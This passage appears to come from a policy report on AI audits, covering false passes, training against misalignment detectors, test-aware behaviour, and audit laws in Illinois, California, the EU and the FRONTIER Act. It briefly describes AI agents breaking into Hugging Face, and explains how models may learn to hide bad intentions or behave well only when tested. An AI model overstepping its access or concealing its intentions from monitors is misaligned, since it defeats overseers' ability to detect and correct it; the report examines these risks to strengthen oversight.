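1 − (1 − 0.037)^20 ≈ 53%.

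The company is therefore more likely than not to have a version it can present as safe, even though that version is no safer than the other nineteen.

Assuming that the versions' results are independent overstates the company's chance of getting a pass by luck. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and if all twenty gave identical answers, the chance of any pass would be only 3.7%. But engineers who study the failures and adjust the next version can do better than luck.

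The odds of passing depend on the rules of the test. The last column below shows the odds for a better model, one that fails only 1% of the time and takes the test once.

| Rules | One version that fails 5% of the time passes | At least one of twenty such versions passes | A version that fails 1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one failure allowed | 3.7% | 53% | 74% |
| 100 questions, no failures allowed | 0.6% | 11% | 37% |
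| 300 questions, three failures allowed | 0.02% | 0.3% | 65% |
| 100 questions, then 100 new ones for one winner, with one failure allowed each time | 0.1% | 2% | 54% |

A stricter pass mark keeps out most versions that would pass by luck, but it also rejects the better model nearly two times in three. A longer test does much better on both counts, so a heavier audit is safer in this respect. But if the developer has trained on the questions, adding more of the same kind doesn't help.

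### Selecting models with a detector and training against it

Choosing models by a test may still do much less damage than training them to pass it. The argument usually concerns misalignment detectors, tests meant to flag models with bad intentions.

Suppose one training method in five produces a trustworthy model, and a detector clears 90% of trustworthy models and 15% of the others. If a developer makes 100 models by 100 different methods, the detector will clear 18 of the 20 trustworthy ones and 12 of the 80 untrustworthy ones, so 60% of the models it clears are trustworthy. A developer who throws away each flagged model and tries another method raises the chance of ending up with a trustworthy model from 20% to 60%.

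Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training whenever the detector flags it. Training makes small changes to the model and favours those that reduce the penalty. If hiding bad intentions takes a smaller change than removing them, training will mostly teach the model to hide them. In the worst case, every untrustworthy model learns to pass, and a clear result leaves the chance that the model is untrustworthy at 20%.

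The damage from training against a detector depends on how easy the detector is to fool. A model might also respond to the penalty by improving. *AuditBench* trained its harder models not to confess, which isn't the same as training them against a detector, so they are only indirect evidence of concealment.

Selection also loses most of its advantage if the attempts are too similar. Suppose all the versions share one early design decision, which has a 20% chance of making every version trustworthy and an 80% chance of making none so. The developer tests ten versions. If none is trustworthy, each has a 15% chance of passing by mistake, so the chance that at least one passes is 80% [1 − 0.85^10]. Finding a version that passes therefore raises the chance that it is trustworthy only from 20% to about 24%. The twenty versions in the earlier example were an extreme case, because none of them was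 safe.

Real developers are somewhere between these two cases. They seldom choose their next method at random, and if they use the detector's results to decide what to change, selection becomes a slow form of training. The detector also can't help much if trustworthy models are very rare. If only one method in fifty works, a model that passes has only an 11% chance of being trustworthy, even when the methods are unrelated.

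As a precaution, developers should keep at least some detectors out of training and record each use of them. An auditor should then ask which tests the company trained against and give their results little weight.

### Good behaviour only under test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Official tests followed a set pattern in a laboratory. The software detected a test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and then ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

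The regulators had measured the right pollutants, but the cars behaved differently when they were being tested. The cars did not pass by luck, so more laboratory tests of the same kind would have given the same reassuring result. The scheme began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that lowered a car's emissions during tests. An AI model might come to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, if it recognises tests, as many models do, and training has rewarded it for behaving well in them. The nearest equivalent of the road test is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use.

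### Remedies and their limits

If developers don't know the questions, they can't train on them. New questions also help catch models that passed by luck. In the example of the twenty versions, a second test with fresh questions cut the chance of a false pass from 53% to 2%. But a company usually runs its models on its own servers, so it can record the questions as the auditor asks them. Each question therefore stays secret only until its first use, unless the auditor can run the model elsewhere or a contract forbids the company from looking at the questions.

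Secrecy has other drawbacks. A new set of questions may be harder than the last, which makes comparisons unfair. The auditor can repeat a few old questions to adjust for this, but those are the ones most likely to have leaked. A secret test is also hard for outsiders to criticise. Stewart and colleagues could show what was wrong with HarmBench because they could see how each model had done on each question. Secrecy also can't make up for a bad definition of safety, such as one based only on answers to a questionnaire.

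Test designers can mark their data by putting a unique string of characters in every file. Honest developers can search for the string and remove those files before training. If a model later reproduces the string, it was probably trained on at least one of them. This works well against accidental training on the test, but a dishonest developer can delete the string or reword the questions, so a model that doesn't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the test.

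Comparing a model's results on published and new questions gives better evidence. Suppose a model fails 3 of 300 published questions but 18 of 300 equally difficult new ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, and it suggests that the developer has overfitted to the published set. The comparison works even if the developer reworded the questions, but someone has to confirm that the two sets are equally difficult.

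Registering the method means recording the number of versions, the pass mark and the scoring rules before the test begins. A complete register would show that nineteen other versions had failed. It would also make it harder for the auditor to choose whichever analysis gives the most convenient result. The register should also include an automated auditor's briefing, since Slater and colleagues found that the briefing can shift the scores.

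A public register would help the company prepare, so the auditor could file the plan with a regulator and publish it after the audit. The main loophole is that a company can rehearse a public test privately as often as it likes and register only the final attempt. Registration therefore works best with secret questions. The auditor should also be free to investigate surprises, as long as the report separates planned tests from unplanned ones.

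Giving auditors discretion is the most promising remedy for a test that is too narrow, because an auditor who can follow leads may find dangers that are not on any checklist, such as software that behaves differently on a test stand. Discretion also makes it harder for the company to prepare, since even the auditor may not know at the start what the audit will involve.

### Why some tests should stay fixed

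Giving auditors discretion makes their results harder to compare. A regulator can't tell which of two companies is safer if one auditor studied cyberattacks and the other studied biological weapons.

Companies can also influence an audit more easily when the auditor decides what to cover. A company may persuade an auditor, especially one it pays, to drop an awkward subject. If the rules require every audit to cover that subject, the omission is obvious.

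Fixed tests also make cheating easier to prove. The road measurements counted against Volkswagen because they could be compared with a legal limit and a standard test. In New York, the state could recheck the city's work because the law specified what each audit had to contain. Someone reviewing a purely discretionary audit could often say only that they would have done it differently.

Such proof is useful only if someone looks for it. Volkswagen sold the cars for years before regulators exposed the software, and New York City's officials missed most of the problems that the state later identified. Bogen recommends that policymakers decide beforehand what would count as mere box-ticking and what should happen after each possible finding. Otherwise a company can acknowledge a bad result without changing anything.

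Regulators can also learn more from a failed fixed test than from a passed one. A pass may result from memorisation, selection or good behaviour that the system shows only when tested. But if a system fails after its developer has had months to prepare for the questions, it probably has a real problem, unless the questions are faulty. Regulators could therefore let a failure delay a release without treating a pass as proof that the system is safe.

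## How audited companies weaken the audits that constrain them

A failed test can delay a release only if the company has let someone run the test properly. Companies can prevent proper testing, and they have more reason to do so as an audit's fees, delays and embarrassing findings increase. They may therefore weaken a demanding audit so much that it achieves less than a light one they would have tolerated.

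A company can oppose a rule requiring audits before it becomes law. If that fails, it can hire a lenient auditor or limit the auditor's time, access or freedom to publish, or it can comply only on paper. It can also withdraw the promises that the auditor would have checked.

### When it pays to dodge an audit

Suppose a law requires a $1 million audit, the maximum fine for skipping it is also $1 million, and regulators catch half of the companies that skip it. The expected fine is

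0.5 × $1 million = $500,000.

A company that cares only about these sums saves $500,000 on average by skipping the audit, even if the court always imposes the maximum.

The same fine could enforce a lighter audit. If the audit cost $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-1, a company would save $200,000 on average by doing it rather than risking the fine. If the audit cost $5 million, skipping it would save $4.5 million on average. For the $1 million audit, the fine would have to exceed $2 million for compliance to be cheaper. Catching every offender without raising the fine would only make the two options equally expensive.

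Few companies would skip an audit if they had to publish the result, because anyone could see that the report was missing. A hollow audit is harder to spot. Suppose a company can buy one for $300,000, and regulators again detect half of them. Including fines, the hollow audit then costs $800,000 on average, which is still less than an honest one. Regulators would have to detect more than 70% of hollow audits to make the honest audit cheaper.

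These sums leave out most of what a large company would worry about. A company that dodges an audit may lose customers' trust, or a government contract that requires one. If these losses exceed $1 million whenever regulators catch it, the honest $1 million audit is cheaper than skipping it. Losses could easily be that large, since the Illinois audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If skipping the audit also adds a 0.1% chance of paying an extra $1 billion in damages after a disaster, that alone is an expected cost of $1 million.

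But the sums also leave out some costs of an honest audit. If the audit delays a product and the delay costs the company $10 million, the losses from getting caught have to exceed $21 million for the audit to be worthwhile. An honest audit may also produce a report that a plaintiff can use in court. A regulator who only lowers the auditor's fee may therefore not reduce companies' resistance much.

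### The audit clause that California dropped

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required audits of frontier developers. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that the audits begin in 2028, but a later version moved the date up to January 2026. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to hire an auditor every year, give them any unredacted material they needed, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

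The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The auditor would therefore have had to judge how dangerous the model was as well as whether the paperwork was in order.

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). It is hard to tell how much of this opposition was to the audits. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes other provisions that developers might have disliked more. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to keep the ability to switch off their models.

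Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill in September, and his message doesn't mention audits. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble".

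Audits came up again the next year in SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding yearly outside audits, but auditors would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The law that California enacted that September does not require even these lighter audits.

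The committee recorded industry positions on a version of SB 53 that had no audit clause. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed that version, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. These positions therefore don't explain why the audit clause was removed.

California's experience supports the claim only loosely. Companies resisted SB 1047, which required demanding audits, and the bill failed. But the lighter audit clause proposed for SB 53 failed too, while Illinois enacted a yearly audit in 2026 that is closer in strictness to the SB 53 proposal than to SB 1047. How demanding the audits were can't have been the only factor in whether they became law.

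### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When a law requires an audit, the audited company usually hires the auditor. It can therefore go auditor shopping, looking for whoever will write the most favourable report at the lowest price. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on the auditing literature and on nine regimes in other industries, including nuclear security and aviation. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient in order to be hired again, and auditors appointed by a public body to have a reason to do good work. They compare how the nine regimes work but do not measure how well each performs.

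Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants likely to pollute heavily to commission a yearly audit. In the scheme the trial examined, an auditor visited each plant three times a year for about a day each time, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500). According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a thorough audit of a textile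 plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many reputable auditors said they had reduced or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for 233 plants chosen at random and left it unchanged for another 240.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
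| **Payment** | The plant negotiated a price and paid it | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| **Checking** | Nobody routinely checked the readings | Independent engineers took new measurements after a random 20% of visits |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more |

The researchers also arranged independent measurements at plants in the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the true pollution levels. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, but only 19% really belonged there, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. (J-PAL is the research network through which the trial's economists work.)

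Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Across all pollutants, such false reports made up 29% of the total under the old system, and the new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. The new reports were still imperfect, as too many readings fell just below the limit.

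Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions the most. One measure of water pollution was, on average, about half as high as at plants in the old system.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits and independent checks cost about $580 more per plant each year and bring $7,275 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They treat both figures as tentative and could not rule out that the change left society no better off overall.

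Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. The state's software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and the plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Whether the burden or the payment was to blame

The Gujarat trial is often the best evidence either side of this dispute has, but it supports changing who hires the auditor more than it supports making audits lighter. The old audits were light, with three short visits a year, and plants still bought false reports. The new audits required more work from auditors and threatened plants more because they exposed more violations, yet the reports became more accurate. A company can therefore weaken even a light audit, and a more demanding one can work if the company doesn't control the auditor.

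The plants did gain in one respect, because a central fund paid for the new audits. The trial therefore doesn't show how plants would have reacted to a more accurate audit that they had to pay for themselves.

It also doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, since the researchers introduced several together. Random assignment, independent checks and rewards for accuracy may each have helped. The higher fee, nearly twice what plants paid under the old system, may have helped too. Comparing the same auditors under both systems doesn't settle this, because they also earned more for the new audits. Some may have skipped measurements under the old system only because the price didn't cover the laboratory work.

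A second part of the experiment tested more frequent inspections. Extra inspectors working for the regulator raised the average number of inspections at randomly chosen plants from 1.39 to 3.14 a year. The regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but did not impose significantly more costly penalties. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect of the new audits and too little to distinguish from chance. These results were preliminary. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment was still too remote, and that the regulator may already have known about most of the worst polluters.

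Plants in Gujarat also resisted audits in other ways. About 30% submitted no audit report in a typical year of the trial, and many of them escaped punishment. This share was similar under both audit systems, so independent auditors did not noticeably drive plants away, but they did not solve the enforcement problem either. Industry had also gone to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use. Companies can therefore help make audits worthless and then use that as a reason to abolish them.

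The trial did not vary the length or depth of the audits, so it can't show whether a six-month audit would have provoked more resistance than three day-long visits. The central claim therefore remains plausible but untested.

### Paying for AI audits

An AI auditor who depends on the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, as in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts may become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead. Insurers have a particular interest in accurate reports because they may have to pay for accidents. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence about how well each works.

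Illinois takes a smaller step by barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, according to Mondaq. The developer still has to find and hire its auditor, so this rule alone doesn't prevent auditor shopping.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the trial needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations testing frontier AI employ only a few hundred people full-time, and many of these organisations concentrate on one kind of danger. A random draw could send experts on biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity. A regulator could instead assign a team of suitable specialists without letting the company choose them.

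Checking the auditor would also be harder. An engineer in Gujarat could return to a plant within days and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. An AI system may have changed by then, and much of an auditor's conclusion depends on judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Companies may resist this because it exposes their secrets to more people, but a regulator could limit it to a random sample of audits, as in Gujarat. Auditors would then have a reason to be careful in every audit.

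Public auditors are another option. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the stakes are high. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, security and black-box tests. Public auditors would be more independent but somewhat less flexible, because public bodies are often slower to obtain staff and money, and a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for the work.

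Auditors would still depend on companies for access even if someone else paid them. METR takes no payment, but it needs developers to let it in. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid damaging findings because future access depends on good relations with the company. A similar worry affected the drafting of METR's Hugging Face report. A legal right of access would address this better than changing who pays.

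### Shorter tests and private contracts

A company may accept an independent auditor and still give them too little time. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors of frontier models rarely get more than a few weeks, and that developers often cut this to days. Certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months. AI assessors also have far fewer staff and much less computing power than the developer, so they can't compensate by working faster.

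A company may set short audit deadlines because it is racing to release a product, not because it wants to weaken the audit. The same race leaves developers less time for their own safety tests. If the claim about heavy audits is right, companies would cut the most burdensome tests more than the others, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

It can also be hard to tell whether problems with access are deliberate. Brundage and colleagues describe assessors facing very low limits on how many questions they can ask, models that change partway through a test, and providers that substitute a weaker model when their servers are busy. Many of these problems are probably accidents, but they affect the audit just as deliberate ones would. An auditor who tests a weaker model may wrongly conclude that the system lacks a dangerous ability. The contract should therefore lock the version under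 test and extend the deadline if the company changes it.

Most of these contracts are confidential, so regulators and the public rarely see the terms that set what the assessor may examine and publish. A reader of a short, reassuring report can't tell whether the assessor found no problems or wasn't allowed to look for them. Publishing the terms would be a small burden on the company and would reveal such restrictions, although it would not remove them.

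### Vague promises and withdrawn ones

A company can comply on paper without giving its auditor false data. If the auditor checks the company against its own safety policy, the company can write a policy that is easy to follow. Brundage and colleagues find that developers' policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about precautions. An auditor can confirm that a company "considered" a danger without learning whether the company did anything about it.

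Governments could make this worse by rewarding companies for being audited, regardless of the result. Some people have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits if they agree to be audited. Brundage and colleagues caution that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave nearly everyone worse off. Such protection would also give companies a reason to buy even a shallow audit.

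A company can also remove a promise from its policy when keeping it puts the company at too great a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals overtake it, and the world may be no safer. The argument against it is that a safety pledge is most valuable when competition makes it hard to keep, so dropping it for that reason removes its main use.

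A pause by one developer could achieve little, but a company that relied on this reasoning could abandon almost any expensive precaution. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and specified what its rivals would have to do first. If the company now continued without adequate safeguards in a close race, an auditor checking it against its current policy would find no breach. The earlier pledge would have given the auditor grounds to object.

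The change is weak evidence about audits, because no outside auditor was about to enforce the pledge. Later that year Anthropic also gave METR much deeper access to its systems. Companies may object less to outside scrutiny than to rules that could force them to stop, though one company's behaviour can't establish this.

### Why some developers now support audit laws

Companies don't always fight audits. In 2026, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law SB 315, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", Mondaq reports. That September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest AI companies to submit to independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI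 models*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

Safety incidents may explain part of the change. OpenAI had an obvious reason to welcome outside checks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the break-in may have made federal audits easier to support in September. But OpenAI's position had begun to change by May, when it released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315.

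A single national rule would also suit a company that otherwise has to follow a different law in each state. OpenAI has said that the three state laws "are beginning to create a de facto national framework". If most states copy one another, a developer can satisfy them all with one set of procedures. A company that wants uniform rules may also want good audits, but it has a reason to support whichever version of the law is likely to spread, and to try to influence it early.

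A legal duty also binds a company's competitors. A developer that volunteers for a long audit may fall behind one that doesn't, but a common rule delays both. The reasoning behind Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge also suggests that a company may accept a restriction alongside its competitors that it wouldn't keep alone. Large developers may even gain if smaller ones struggle to pay for audits, but the Illinois revenue threshold limits this advantage.

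The main explanation is probably that the requirements are mild. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and developers will have to publish only a high-level summary of the results. Auditors are supposed to follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. SB 1047 also required yearly audits, but it combined them with a duty not to release unreasonably dangerous models. OpenAI may have objected to that duty, or to other parts of the bill, more than to the audits.

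OpenAI's support is therefore compatible with the claim that heavier audits provoke more resistance, but it counts against the stronger view that developers will weaken any audit they can. It also gives legislators a chance, while the companies are willing to cooperate, to settle who appoints the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see. That willingness will be tested harder when an audit law lets an outsider's finding delay a profitable release.

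## How current laws and agreements decide how deep an audit goes

None of the frontier AI laws enacted so far lets an auditor delay a release. Only Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, starting in 2028. California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these disclosure rules with the "independent verification" Illinois added.

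The table compares these rules with a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create two kinds of check for companies of different sizes. The Illinois column follows the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), from before the governor signed it. Law firms' summaries of the signed act match that text on the audit report, the starting date and the fines.

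| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
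| **What the outsider judges** | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | No outside check required | The model's risks | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the precautions are adequate |
| **Access** | "Materials reasonably necessary" | None required | Enough to test the model, including versions with fewer safeguards | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted |
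| **Frequency** | Yearly from 2028 | None set | Before release, with exceptions | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| **Who chooses the outsider** | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer | The developer, from organisations the government has licensed |
| **What the public sees** | A summary and a redacted report | The developer's framework and summaries of its own assessments | A summary, where needed to reduce risk | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
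| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | Under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| **Status in early December 2026** | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | California: in force. New York: takes effect in January 2027 | In use, voluntary | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |

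The question an auditor has to answer largely determines how much they may see. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both provide for access to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the work. An auditor who only has to confirm that the company ran a test needs the test records, but one who also has to judge whether the test was good enough may need the model itself. A law that requires only a compliance audit can therefore keep the audit shallow without explicitly restricting access.

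### What the Illinois auditor has to do

The Illinois act requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions and must then follow them. It can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

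The auditor checks compliance with the framework and with other duties in the same section of the act. Developers must publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the methods and information the auditor used, which may help readers judge how careful the audit was.

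The act sets no minimum length for the audit and doesn't require the auditor to test a model. It gives the auditor access to "materials" but doesn't mention staff or systems, although an auditor could argue that interviews are necessary. The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. The Illinois text therefore doesn't firmly support Chiodo's advice that auditors mainly need access to people. An ambitious auditor with a willing client could do much of an AAL-2 audit under this law, but another could probably satisfy it with little more than the document review in AAL-1.

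The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself but must explain them. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so officials may struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

The Illinois bill doesn't define "substantially complied", but the phrase presumably excuses small lapses. Suppose a company keeps 38 of the 40 promises in its framework. If it broke the other two by filing a report a day late and leaving a typo on its website, the auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance. If it skipped the only test of whether thieves could copy its model weights, keeping 95% of its promises would be weak grounds for that finding. The auditor has to judge how much each lapse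 matters, and the bill refers them to auditing standards that hardly exist yet, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

### A weak framework, followed faithfully

Suppose a developer's framework contains one test for biological weapons. Staff ask the model 200 published questions, once each, and give it no tools. If it scores below 60%, the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. The latest model scores 55%, so the company releases it. With laboratory software and several attempts at each question, the model would have scored 80%, but nobody has tested it that way.

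The auditor confirms that the framework covers all ten subjects. The test records show that staff tested the right version of the model and added up the score correctly. Senior managers reviewed the result before release, and the company published everything the act requires. The auditor can truthfully report that the developer substantially complied with the act, that its internal controls worked as designed and that there were no material deviations.

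The public couldn't learn from the report whether 60% was a sensible threshold, whether the staff got the model to perform as well as it could, or whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Newspapers might still write that the company had "passed its safety audit".

The Illinois act does not forbid the auditor from raising these doubts. The auditor could state in the methods section that they did not examine the quality of the test. But the act requires recommendations only where the auditor finds a deviation, and only on how to comply better. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has little reason to volunteer more.

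The auditor can make more use of the ban on misleading statements. If the company had announced that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, while its own engineers had privately raised the score to 80%, the auditor could report a breach of the act. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company that never ran the harder test could try to claim this exemption, so skipping the test may be legally safer than running it.

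Suppose a second developer sets its threshold at 30% and promises that outside specialists will finish testing every model before release. One of the outside tests finishes a week late, after the model has gone on sale. The auditor would probably have to report a material deviation, so this developer would get a worse report than the first despite being more careful. The attorney general could also seek a fine of up to $1 million because the company had broken its own framework.

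This gives developers a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts it, because rivals, journalists and insurers can compare the two and see which is weaker. But readers must understand why a one-attempt test without tools is easy to pass, and a favourable audit report may discourage them from checking. The simplest improvement would be to require the auditor to state, next to the verdict on compliance, whether they examined how adequate the framework is and what they concluded.

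### California and New York

According to DLA Piper (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the audit in the other two states. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the developer can lawfully answer that none were. In California or New York, the developer with the weak biological test would publish the same framework and result, and no outsider would have to confirm either.

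California has also tried to regulate auditors directly. AB 1405, as it stood in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. SB 813, in its first version from the same year, would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 (2026) also deals with auditors, but none of the three measures requires a developer to commission an audit.

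Such measures can improve auditors without making audits deeper. They could still help once another state, an insurer or a large customer demands an audit, because the developer would have accountable auditors to choose from. SB 813's legal defence would also give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily. But a company that wants the defence will prefer the least demanding certifier, so the value of certification would depend on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

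### Europe's full and lighter evaluations

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) focuses more on the model than on the company's paperwork. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The American laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

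A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the market. Independent outside evaluators must take part in the testing, and the signatory should give them enough access, staff and time. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Outside evaluators would have a fair chance of noticing that the weak biological test understated the model's ability, because their job is to find out what the model can do rather than to check whether the company followed its own instructions.

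Between full assessments, the Code provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which need not meet the standards for a full one. The developer decides in advance what will trigger them, such as the passage of a period of time, a stage of training or a new tool. If the results are worrying, the developer has to look more deeply or repeat the full assessment. No other rule in the table uses light checks so explicitly to decide when a deep one is necessary. The weakness is that the developer chooses the triggers and usually runs the light tests itself.

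The duty to use outside evaluators has two large exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is reasonable while auditors are scarce, but it also exempts companies that most auditors can't or won't work for. The Code also doesn't require a yearly audit of the whole company, so an evaluator could examine a model thoroughly without learning how managers make release decisions.

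Fines under the AI Act can be far larger than those in Illinois. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the act, but not for breaking the voluntary Code as such. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require yearly audits of large developers and copies much of the Illinois wording, with two improvements. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were strict enough, the 60% threshold in the earlier example would be unlawful, and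 even a compliance auditor could object to it.

"Very large" developers would face a stricter check. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including the risk from models that only employees use. The government could withdraw an IVO's licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete.

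This arrangement gives the IVO a lot of flexibility but holds it to account. In its licence application, the IVO proposes its own tests and explains how it will keep them up to date. It decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months, and must send another report within seven days if it concludes an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If the company restricts the IVO's access, the assessment report must describe any material limits. The government can also order extra assessments to check a finding, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution measurements.

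The standard of safety is less satisfactory. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.04 × $1 trillion = $40 billion,

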